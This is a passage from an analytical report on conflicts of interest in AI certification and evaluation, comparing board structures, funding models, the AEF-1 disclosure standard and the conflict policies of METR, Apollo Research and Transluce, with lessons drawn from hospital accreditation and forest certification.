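| Donations | Grants from donors, directly or through a charitable fund | The donor, usually by not renewing | Donors' AI investments, and their choice of whom to support |
| Free tokens and access | Credits or accounts from the developer | The developer, at once unless a contract prevents it | Dependence on the company under assessment |
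| Voluntary industry fund | Developers pay a fund, which picks and pays certifiers | Any developer can leave; together they can close it | The industry's shared interests, and influence over the fund's board |
| Insurance | Developers pay premiums; insurers pay for checks | Insurers can exclude AI; developers can change insurer unless the law limits their choice | Capped losses, competition for customers, and sales of certificates by the insurer |
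| State budget | The government runs tests or hires certifiers | The government or legislature | Political pressure and support for national industry |
| Compulsory levy | Developers pay a protected fund under the law | The legislature | Lobbying over the rate and over who runs the fund |

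## Who sits on the board and what it controls

A board of directors usually decides how a certifier spends its money, whoever provides it. Judging a board requires knowing who the directors are and which decisions they control.

### The powers that matter

Some boards approve individual certificates, which is the most direct power a director can have over a developer. An executive of the assessed company who sat on the board would be judging their own employer. An executive of a rival would have a reason to find fault and would see a competitor's confidential test results. Hearing appeals carries much the same risk, because the board can reverse the assessors' findings.

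The power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive is less direct but affects more of the certifier's work. If a board forces out a chief executive soon after the certifier fails an important client, the successor will probably be reluctant to fail another, even if no director mentions a report. Directors also set the budget. If they cut the money for repeat tests, for example, the certifier would find fewer faults without anyone having altered a result.

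Standards apply to every client, and all developers gain from a lower pass mark, so a director's tie to the industry in general matters as much in setting standards as a tie to one company. But outsiders can watch standard-setting more easily than the board's other powers. A certifier can publish a draft standard, invite comments and explain its changes, whereas the public rarely learns what directors said about an appeal or a chief executive's contract. An industry tie is therefore most dangerous where directors can decide a single case in private or punish the people who decide it.

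### How to check a board

The check takes six steps:

1. List every director who has a vote. Put advisers, fellows and "affiliates" on a separate list, because a famous adviser may have no power at all.
2. Record each director's current employer, employers over the past five years or so, consulting work, and shares or options in AI companies. Someone who left a developer three years ago may still own shares worth far more than a salary.
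3. Find out who nominated each director, and who can remove or reappoint them.
4. For each of the powers above, find how many votes a decision needs and how many directors must attend for the vote to count (the quorum).
5. Read the recusal rule. It should state who decides that a director has a conflict, whether that director leaves the room, and how the absence affects the count.
6. Find out who signs certificates and who hears appeals, and whether directors can see draft findings or contact the assessors.

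The last step checks whether the certifier keeps its board out of certification decisions. This separation helps, but the more secure the decision-makers' jobs are, the better it works. If the board can dismiss the head of certification at a month's notice, directors can influence a draft without seeing it.

### Votes, vetoes and absences

Most descriptions of a board stop at the first two steps and report a headcount, such as "three of nine directors come from industry". The same three directors can be powerless or decisive, depending on the voting rule. Let n be the number of votes available, q the number a decision needs, and k the number that the industry directors hold. They can pass a decision alone if k is at least q. They can block one if the other directors are too few to pass it without them:

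> n − k < q

| Voting rule on a board of nine with three industry directors | Votes needed | Can the three pass a decision alone? | Can the three block one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all nine | 5 | No | No |
| Majority of those present, when only two others attend | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Three-quarters of all nine | 7 | No | Yes |
| Majority of all nine, with industry consent required | 5 | No | Yes |

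Recusal can have the same effect as a vote for the client. Suppose the board needs a majority of all nine directors to withdraw a certificate, and the three industry directors properly recuse themselves. Five of the remaining six must then vote for withdrawal, so the certificate stands if two of them don't. If all nine had voted, it would have taken five to save it. A better rule would require a majority of the directors who remain.

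The count of directors also leaves out who has the right to nominate them. If a trade association chose a retired professor for the board and decides on reappointment every two years, it has some influence over the professor's vote, even though the professor looks independent on a list of directors.

### Three designs

One design keeps the industry off the board. California's draft AI commission of January 2026 took this approach by barring members from AI jobs and from owning most AI shares. The rule is simple and keeps confidential findings away from competitors, but it is hard to decide who counts as industry. A ban on only current employees would admit a director who left a developer last month with a large shareholding. A ban on everyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

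Excluding companies from the board may also provoke them to set up a friendlier scheme. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) considers this problem for a proposed AI label led by civil society. The Forum, which is backed by 54 states, saw a risk of capture if companies and governments took part, and a risk of backlash and rival labels if they did not, so it suggested a "symbolic inclusion" of both. However, a company with a symbolic seat can advertise its involvement while contributing little knowledge.

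The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for responsibly managed forests, balances interests instead of excluding them. FSC divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes, and splits each chamber's votes equally between the global North and South. Its board has 12 directors, four from each chamber, who serve four-year terms, according to FSC's *Global Governance & Staff*. Separate accredited firms conduct audits and issue certificates, so the board does not decide whether a particular forest passes.

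Industry holds a third of the votes at FSC's general assembly, but a motion needs the agreement of all three chambers. If that means a majority within each chamber, then half of the economic chamber, holding about 17% of all votes, can block a reform that everyone else supports. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* claims that this happened at the 2022 assembly in Bali. Earthsight is a campaign group that had organised an open letter demanding the reforms, so it was a party to the dispute. The environmental and social chambers hold the same veto, so industry could not have loosened the rules alone. Because a three-way veto protects existing rules, the first version of a new AI certifier's standard would be unusually important if the certifier adopted this system.

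A third design leaves the board as it is and adds a separate body to watch over impartiality. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, requires such a body. European Accreditation's *Question 44.6 ISO/IEC 17065* (2022), guidance from the association of Europe's national accreditors, quotes the main condition, a balance of interested parties "such that no single interest predominates". The certifier's own staff count as a single interest. The body, usually a committee, must have access to all the information it needs, and it may take a matter to authorities or accreditors if management ignores its advice.

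This committee differs from one that grants certificates. ISO/IEC 17065 also allows a committee to make certification decisions, and European Accreditation explains that such a committee does not need a balance of interests. The people who make the decision must not have carried out the evaluation. This rule guards against people reviewing their own work, but not against pressure from the board.

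The impartiality committee can object, but it does not appoint the chief executive or set the budget. The certifier also chooses whom to invite onto the committee. If a committee had two developers, two business customers, two consumer groups and two members of staff, and both customers built their products on the developers' models, four of the eight members might have the same interests even though the committee looked balanced. Useful evidence would include how often the committee has objected and what management did in response.

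### Hospitals and the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, a private non-profit, inspects most US hospitals. Hospitals call its approval accreditation, but it acts as a certifier because it examines the hospitals themselves. In 2002 it had approved 82% of the hospitals in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. By law, those hospitals counted as meeting Medicare's safety requirements, which made them eligible for payment.

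GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, records who chose the Joint Commission's 29 board members:

| Chosen by, or seat | Members |
|---|---|
| American Hospital Association | 7 |
| American Medical Association | 7 |
| American College of Physicians | 3 |
| American College of Surgeons | 3 |
| American Dental Association | 1 |
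| Nurse | 1 |
| Public members | 6 |
| The Joint Commission's own president | 1 |

The hospitals' association chose seven board members, or 24%. Together with the four associations of doctors and dentists, it chose 21, or 72%. These 21 were not a single bloc, because doctors and hospitals often disagree. But many doctors earned their living in the hospitals under inspection, and the inspectors judged the doctors' work too. The six public members were too few to outvote even the hospitals' seven.

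The Medicare agency checked the Joint Commission's work by having state inspectors visit a sample of approved hospitals within 60 days of the Commission's inspection. GAO analysed the results for 500 hospitals from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had missed serious deficiencies in 123 of those 157, or 78%. It missed 167 of the 241 serious deficiencies, or 69%. At an Alabama hospital, nobody had inspected the fire alarms and extinguishers every year as required. At a Texas hospital, staff had broken state and federal law in preparing and giving drugs.

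The Joint Commission objected that these percentages ignored its successes. If its inspectors find serious faults in 90 of 100 unsafe hospitals, and all 90 fix them before the state visit, state inspectors will find only the remaining ten, and the Joint Commission will appear to have missed 100% of the unsafe hospitals. The objection is sound, so the 78% doesn't measure the Joint Commission's overall accuracy. The figure of 123 out of 500 is more robust. About a quarter of the approved hospitals in the sample had a serious deficiency that the Joint Commission had not caught, and in each case the Medicare agency had considered whether the problem probably existed when the Joint Commission visited.

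A gap of 20% of the sample would have triggered a review of any other approved accreditor's authority. The Joint Commission's gap was 24.6%, but the Medicare agency could not put it on probation or withdraw its authority over hospitals, because Congress had written that authority into law.

This does not prove that the board caused the misses. Hospitals paid the Joint Commission for its inspections, which could have made it just as lenient under a board of complete outsiders. Its methods may also have contributed. It announced its visits in advance and relied partly on hospitals' own assessments of fire safety, while state inspectors usually surveyed fire safety separately. The category that includes fire safety accounted for 87 of the 167 missed deficiencies. A board close to hospitals might have preferred such methods, but GAO did not investigate why the Joint Commission chose them.

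The state inspectors were also inconsistent. They found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their visits in California, Illinois and Ohio, in fewer than 10% in Florida and New York, and in none in Louisiana. Hospitals can't have differed that much, so some states must have been missing problems or others must have been very strict. The sample also wasn't representative of all approved hospitals. To isolate the board's effect, a researcher would need its membership to change while fees and methods stayed the same, much as Standard & Poor's switch to charging issuers isolated the effect of fees on bond ratings.

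The Joint Commission moved to unannounced inspections in 2006. In 2008 Congress voted to end the commission's special legal status from 2010, so it now needs the Medicare agency's approval like other accreditors. But in 2011 GAO still described federal oversight of inspections at long-term care hospitals as limited.

The list of board members also leaves out the certifier's ties to affiliated organizations. The Joint Commission, for example, has had a non-profit affiliate since 1986 that advises hospitals, according to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006). If a certifier has a consulting arm, the check should cover both boards and any members they share.

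### Should developers have seats?

Industry groups in California argued that setting practical standards requires people who build the systems. The Joint Commission's record lends some support to this. Its president told GAO that Medicare had not fully updated its requirements since 1986, while the Joint Commission revised its standards every year and had over 100 with no Medicare counterpart. State inspectors were using the 1985 edition of the fire code, and the Joint Commission had lobbied for the 2000 edition. Its board's close ties to hospitals had evidently not kept the written standards low. GAO found problems in how it detected breaches, which suggests that the strictness of a certifier's published standard is not a reliable sign of its independence.

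More developers will also use a certifier's standards if they are workable. Few will agree to a test that requires them to freeze a model for six months, and a developer's engineer on the board could explain why before the certifier adopts it. Someone who has run such tests might also notice when a developer is exaggerating the burden of compliance.

Deference to expertise can go too far. When Congress gave the Joint Commission its role in 1965, it barred federal authorities from setting hospital safety standards higher than the Joint Commission's own. This in effect let the industry's experts limit how strict federal standards could be, until Congress changed the law.

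The industry can contribute its knowledge through a technical committee whose members have no say over the chief executive or appeals. The Joint Commission drew up standards with a committee that included hospitals, government and consumers.

Mixed boards already exist in AI. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists directors from Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Ford Foundation. The mix is reasonable because the partnership is a forum and does not certify anything. If the same board heard appeals against failed assessments, at least five directors would work for potential clients.

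### What AI certifiers publish about their boards

Fathom, which proposed California's SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier, names its executives and 18 "affiliate members" on its website, but no board of directors. The affiliates are mostly academics and think-tank researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. There is no indication on the page that they have a vote, so their reputations are little evidence of who controls Fathom. Fathom states that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. A director could still work for a developer or own shares in one, which is hard to check when the website doesn't name the directors.

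Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, a summary of Fathom's 2024 tax return, reports that Fathom does any lobbying through a separate entity, Meridian Governance, although it did none that year. Meridian has the tax status that US trade associations use. A reader would want to know who Meridian's directors and members are, and whether the same people control both organisations.

Similarly, METR's website groups its people under headings such as leadership, technical staff and advisors, but has no heading for a board. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which summarises METR's tax return for 2024, lists one person as a director, Adam Gleave, who was unpaid. Gleave co-founded FAR AI, one of the groups that had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. The charity database Impala lists three other board members: Elizabeth Barnes, Emma Abele and Rajiv Dattani. All three were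 METR executives in 2024.

If both sources are right, paid executives held three of four seats. That would raise a question about who could hold the chief executive to account, but would not give any developer a vote. Barnes had worked at OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*, and Dattani has since co-founded AIUC. A current list of directors would show whether he kept his seat at METR. It would also help to know whether Barnes or any other director still owns shares in a developer.

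The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is mainly a think tank, but it plans pilot audits, and its staff helped write the AEF-1 standard. Its co-founder Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI. His post *The Launch of AVERI* names the two other directors, Max Henderson and Mike McCormick. McCormick founded Halcyon Futures, which comes first in Brundage's list of AVERI's funders.

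Brundage and McCormick, who founded Halcyon, one of AVERI's funders, hold two of the board's three votes, which is normally enough to carry a decision. McCormick would presumably recuse himself from a vote on whether to keep taking Halcyon's money. If the other two directors then split, the funding would continue. Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding. That limits Halcyon's financial leverage, but he and McCormick would still have a majority on most board decisions.

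AVERI also has close ties to other certifiers. Fathom and AIUC both fund it, and its advisers include Fathom's president, Bri Treece, and two Fathom affiliates, Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball. These ties would hardly matter in an audit of OpenAI or Google, since none of them is to a developer and the advisers have no stated vote. But they would matter a good deal if AVERI informally pressured auditors to improve their work, another role Brundage foresees for it.

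AIUC is a private company, so its investors may have more power than a list of its directors would show. Fortune (2025) reported that Nat Friedman's firm NFDG led its first funding round. Friedman joined Meta the same summer to help run its AI work. Lead investors in start-ups often get a board seat, or a veto over matters such as new shares and a sale of the company. Any such rights for NFDG would be in AIUC's shareholder agreement, which AIUC has no duty to publish. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

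For the three non-profits, the full tax return is the best place to look next. The Internal Revenue Service's Form 990 requires each organisation to name all its directors and state how many voting members are independent. The organisation must also state whether anyone outside the board can appoint directors or must approve the board's decisions, and whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy. These answers cover much of the first three steps and some of the vetoes. Quorum, voting thresholds and the handling of appeals are usually in the bylaws or internal procedures, and a certifier that wants the public to rely on its work could publish those documents.

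## What AI evaluators declare about their own conflicts

A tax return shows who controlled a certifier a year or two ago, but not who tested a particular model. Outsiders usually have to get that information from the evaluator. Several evaluators now publish a conflict-of-interest policy, and METR has attached a checklist of its ties to some of its reports. The checklist comes from the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

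### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for examining them, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and AVERI's staff did too. The people who wrote it were therefore setting rules for their own employers. They knew the work well but had a reason to avoid any rule that their organisations would break.

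AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and covers an evaluator's independence, its access to the system and the transparency of its work. Three of its requirements deal with conflicts of interest:

- Under section 2.2, the "system provider" (the developer) must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and to follow it.
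- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation.

Section 2.4 also has more specific questions about equity, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

AEF-1 bars only one of these ties, control by the developer. Shareholdings and second jobs need only be disclosed, so an evaluator could apparently use a tester who also worked part-time for the developer, as long as the evaluator disclosed the job and the job did not give the developer control. A fee does not in itself amount to financial control, though a developer that paid an evaluator's whole budget might well have it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which Transluce designed to be consistent with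 section 2.3, allows paid evaluations as long as Transluce discloses the payment.

AEF-1 ends with a checklist that restates its requirements as questions. Evaluators answer the questions themselves and publish their answers, which makes the checklist a small self-audit of independence.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes stricter conditions than AEF-1 for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators that frontier AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. The second condition would exclude a consultancy that earned large sums from a developer for other work, while AEF-1's rule on control might not exclude it. But the letter is an appeal to developers,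 and an evaluator can complete AEF-1's checklist without meeting the letter's conditions.

### What METR declared about its work at Anthropic

One example of a declaration comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. These staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

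They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this. It did receive free tokens for the work, which it used mostly to analyse data.

METR answered "No" when asked whether any staff simultaneously worked for the developer or a competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out, with a link to METR's own disclosures, that one METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was correct because the question covered only current jobs, but a reader who looked only at that answer would have missed the most serious personal conflict in the declaration.

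How serious the conflict was depends on how much of the work the evaluator did, and what kind. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so one person could have done as much as 40% of the work, or very little. METR estimated from test scores that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and someone with the same data could repeat that calculation. But the 80% figure was a guess, which METR called substantially uncertain. A person hoping for a job could influence such a guess without noticing, and nobody could point to an error afterwards.

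It isn't obvious which answer would have pleased Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. Investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast, but the same news could embarrass Dario Amodei, who had called in September for the industry to slow down. The job talks still matter, because an evaluator who wants to please a future employer but isn't sure how may avoid being difficult.

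METR broke no rule of AEF-1 by keeping the evaluator on the team and disclosing the talks. California's AB 1405 is much stricter and bans such talks during the audits it covers, but METR's assessment was not one of those audits.

The declaration also covers publication. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

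Redaction makes an evaluator's conflicts of interest more important, though it isn't itself a conflict. When a report includes its evidence, readers can check the reasoning and set aside the author's motives. Here they had to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR said often had several plausible interpretations.

### The policies of METR, Apollo and Transluce

AEF-1 leaves much of the detail to each evaluator's own policy, and these policies differ most on money. Apollo Research tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules from the organisation's internal policy. The table compares them with what METR and Transluce publish.

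| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for evaluations | Takes none | Generally asks clients for fair market value; refuses pay that depends on the outcome | May charge, with disclosure; had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 |
| Other support from developers | Takes no funding, but uses free tokens | Refuses unrelated grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | May accept funding and computing credits, with disclosure |
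| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them from employees of frontier companies | No rule among the four | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
| Staff with a conflict | Reduces the conflict where possible and discloses what remains | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation | Recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it |

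Apollo defends its fees by arguing that, until better arrangements exist, evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger and older industries. Under this client-pays model, Apollo faces pressure to win the next contract. METR avoids that pressure but depends on donors for funding and on developers for access and tokens. Both organizations remain financially dependent on others, so readers have to compare the size of those ties.

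Apollo's rule on staff conflicts is stricter than METR's. A METR evaluator with a conflict may stay on the project if METR can reduce the conflict or discloses it, while an Apollo evaluator with a financial interest must leave the evaluation. But Apollo decides who has a financial interest, and its rule doesn't cover other conflicts, such as a close friendship with the developer's head of safety.

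The reasonable-outsider test in METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, can cover such a friendship. Before applying it, METR's staff must write down the full details of a potential conflict, including how the person contributed. The test has no list of relatives and no time limit, so it can cover ties that nobody anticipated when writing the policy. But METR's staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and people who know and respect a colleague may expect outsiders to trust that colleague as much as they do.

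In January 2026, after publishing its rules, Apollo announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that can have shareholders. Its four rules bar investment from organisations it evaluates but don't mention investors who own shares in those organisations. A venture fund with stakes in both Apollo and OpenAI, for example, could comply with the rules while profiting from a lenient report.

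Transluce provides the most useful figures. In 2025, it received 6% of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Assuming those donors held 70% of their wealth in their employers' shares, these gifts alone would give Transluce an indirect exposure to AI companies of about 27% of its revenue. METR would have refused all of this money. Transluce accepts it but publishes the figures outsiders need to judge its ties to these companies, which few evaluators do.

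These figures could miss donors with a financial stake in a developer, because Transluce counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if the person worked for the developer at the time of the gift. An engineer who left Anthropic on Friday and donated on Monday would not count, even if they still held all their Anthropic shares. Counting anyone who still holds a significant stake would include such donors, but Transluce would then have to ask donors about their investments.

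### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members in November 2026, people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December with a detailed attack on it, noting that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI and about a third are self-citations, although medicine and other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades. The conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors fits on about one page.

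Bak-Coleman begins with an invented case. A founder leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and sets up an evaluator. Their father, who was asked to invest in the company, funds the evaluator through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. He gives the company a good report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

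He seems to be right about the specific questions, but section 2.4 also includes a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. The founder could not honestly claim to have met that requirement while hiding the job offer. Its main weakness is that it relies on evaluators to notice their own conflicts, whereas a checklist is meant to prompt people who would otherwise overlook them or prefer not to mention them. His objections are best read as a list of questions the checklist should ask but doesn't.

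The checklist's clearest omission is recent work for a developer. The employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation, so an evaluator who left OpenAI last month can truthfully answer "No" when evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found that a former OpenAI employee helped with a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. He also found that a former OpenAI consultant, credited in OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. Neither case shows that the findings were wrong. Both researchers probably brought useful knowledge, and they could easily have disclosed their earlier work in a line of the checklist.

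The question also misses job offers, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. METR answered "No" but publicly disclosed the job talks anyway, under either the general duty or its own policy. A less forthcoming evaluator could have given the same answer and disclosed nothing more. Asking whether any evaluator had discussed a job with the developer since the work began would fix this.

AEF-1 addresses direct equity (shares in a particular company rather than a diversified fund) held by an evaluator's spouse, spousal equivalent or dependent. It doesn't extend to siblings, parents or friends, or to a spouse's job that comes without shares. Some limit is necessary, because evaluators may not know what their adult siblings own. A workable rule would cover any close relative's stake or senior job that the evaluator knows about. METR has gone beyond AEF-1's list by disclosing its staff's social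 ties to AI companies.

The employment question is also limited to people working on the evaluation. Bak-Coleman's first post described Rajiv Dattani as a current METR board member, which suggests he kept his seat after co-founding AIUC. If so, METR could assess Anthropic while a METR director ran a company that Anthropic founder Ben Mann had helped to fund, and the employment question would not reveal it. There is no evidence that Dattani influenced any assessment, but readers would still want to know about the tie and whether he took part in decisions about Anthropic.

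Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the hardest to address with a disclosure form. An evaluator may soften a report because it hopes to be invited back, even if it has no shares, job offer or contract to declare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about this pressure. METR wrote that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, but that it still stood by its conclusions. According to a reader's summary in a comment below the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and that it had avoided unflattering claims to preserve working relationships.

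AEF-1 could require evaluators to disclose when their access ends and who can end it, but they would still be under pressure from the developers who control that access. To reduce the pressure, developers would have to give up some of that control, for example by guaranteeing access for several assessments whatever the first one finds. The evaluators who wrote AEF-1 could not grant themselves access, so it is a little unfair to call this a loophole.

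The last objection is that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, like the early Anthropic investors behind some of METR's funding. This omission matters because evaluators can easily ask their largest donors whether they hold such stakes. If the rule covered only donors who provide more than, say, 5% of an evaluator's income, the evaluator wouldn't have to question hundreds of small ones.

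Bak-Coleman overstates his case when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". His examples show ties that readers should have been told about, but he doesn't identify a tie that changed a finding. The wording of AEF-1 does support his narrower claim that it includes too few questions.

### Goodfire and a rival's stake

His remaining objection is that Section 2.2 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. On that clause alone, OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic. The Forum's September letter is better on this point because it rules out evaluators that "frontier AI companies" own or govern, a term that includes rivals.

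Bak-Coleman gives the real example of Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under section 2.4(3), but section 2.2 would not prevent Goodfire from doing the work.

The public announcements establish only that Anthropic invested in Goodfire and that Goodfire will assess OpenAI. They don't show whether Anthropic has kept its shares or has any control over Goodfire. An investor with 2% of the shares and no special rights could do little to influence an assessment, while one with 30% and a board seat could help choose the chief executive. To tell these situations apart, a reader would need to know the size of Anthropic's stake, whether Anthropic can appoint a director or veto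 decisions, and what information Goodfire must give its investors. The last would matter a good deal to OpenAI because its confidential results could reach a competitor.

Anthropic's interests probably conflict too. It would gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, its rival, but it also owns shares in Goodfire and would gain if Goodfire kept a valuable client. Its interest as a shareholder is probably much weaker. If Anthropic owned 2% of Goodfire and the OpenAI contract added $50 million to Goodfire's value, Anthropic's share of the gain would be $1 million, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. The stake is therefore some reason to watch for excessive severity, but it does not show that Goodfire lacks independence in fact.

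### Disclosure, recusal and prohibition

A rule on conflicts has to identify a tie and provide a remedy, usually disclosure, recusal or prohibition. Disclosure leaves the conflicted person in place and warns the reader. Recusal removes that person from a particular decision but keeps them available for other work. Prohibition bans the tie, so the evaluator has to end it or turn down the assignment.

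Scientific journals rely mainly on disclosure and cover a long period. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted the paper. Under that rule, both former OpenAI workers whom Bak-Coleman mentions would have had to declare the connection if it fell within that period. AEF-1's employment question covers only current employment. AB 1405 covers only the previous 12 months, but it can bar a person from the audit.

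These periods differ partly because some remedies leave an evaluator with fewer available staff than others. Suppose an evaluator has ten staff, six of whom have worked for a frontier developer in the past four years, including three for developer A. A four-year disclosure rule would add six lines to its reports. A four-year recusal rule would leave seven people to assess developer A. A four-year ban on anyone who had worked in the industry would leave four, who might lack the right skills. AI evaluators can reasonably object to a long ban on former industry staff, but that objection doesn't apply to a long look-back period for disclosure.

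Medical guideline panels can limit the role of an expert with a conflict of interest without excluding them. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with a product in the guideline. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. This lets the panel use the member's knowledge without giving them direct power over the result, although the member can still persuade those who vote.

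An AI evaluator could copy this arrangement. Someone who had recently left OpenAI could explain how its systems work and help design the tests, while colleagues without such ties interpreted the results and signed the report. Similarly, METR could have let the evaluator who was in job talks analyse test scores but not help estimate how much AI was contributing.

Recusal works only when the conflict belongs to an individual. If a rival of the company being evaluated owns a large part of the evaluator, the whole staff shares the conflict, and no unconflicted colleague can step in. The evaluator can then disclose the stake, get rid of it or decline the job. Prohibition makes the most sense for such stakes and for payments that depend on the result, since a good evaluation requires neither.

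### When a warning makes advice worse

AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, which assumes that readers who know about a conflict can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) and found that disclosure could leave people worse off.

In one experiment, 147 students played a game about jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar more closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimator a written suggestion.

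The researchers varied how they paid the advisers. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The estimators in only one of those two groups learned how their adviser was paid. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| How advisers were paid | Average suggestion | Average guess by estimators |
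|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4. It also made the estimators more sceptical. Their guesses averaged $6.02 below the advice with disclosure, compared with $3.35 below it without. But this extra discount of $2.67 was too small to offset the extra $4 of exaggeration. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and their advisers earned more.

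Guesses about individual jars were less accurate with disclosure than without it, even though the average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right. People tended to guess too low when they had honest advice, so biased advice pulled the average up towards the truth.

The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, and because they felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned. The second reason is more worrying for AI evaluation because it could affect even an honest evaluator. After declaring its free tokens and its staff's job talks, an evaluator might feel it had dealt with the conflict and take less care over a doubtful judgment.

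The comparison has limits. The students were strangers playing for small sums, with no reputation to protect, while an evaluator that exaggerates may face critics for years. The advisers also could not avoid their conflict, whereas an evaluator can postpone job talks or refuse a gift, and may do so because disclosing them would be embarrassing. The experiment could not show this benefit of disclosure.

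The estimators knew which way their advisers were biased, but not by how much, and they could not examine the jar themselves. A reader of a heavily redacted AI assessment is in a similar position, and may not even know the direction of the bias. Disclosure is most useful when the report also gives readers enough evidence to form their own view. When a developer has removed that evidence, the stronger remedy is to keep people with serious conflicts away from the judgments that readers can't check.

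## Whether a certifier can audit its own independence

Readers can take a conflict of interest into account only if the certifier has found and disclosed it. Before an evaluator can fill in a checklist such as AEF-1's, someone on its staff has to look for ties to developers and decide which ones matter. This self-audit has five steps, and each can fail even when everyone is honest.

| Step | Honest failure | Dishonest failure |
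|---|---|---|
| Decide what counts as a tie | The policy covers shares, but nobody thought of free tokens | A director who earns consulting fees from a developer leaves such fees out of the policy |
| Find the ties | An evaluator doesn't know that her husband owns a developer's shares | An evaluator leaves a job offer off the form |
| Judge their weight | Managers trust a colleague and assume outsiders will too | Managers call a tie minor because replacing the evaluator would delay a paid report |
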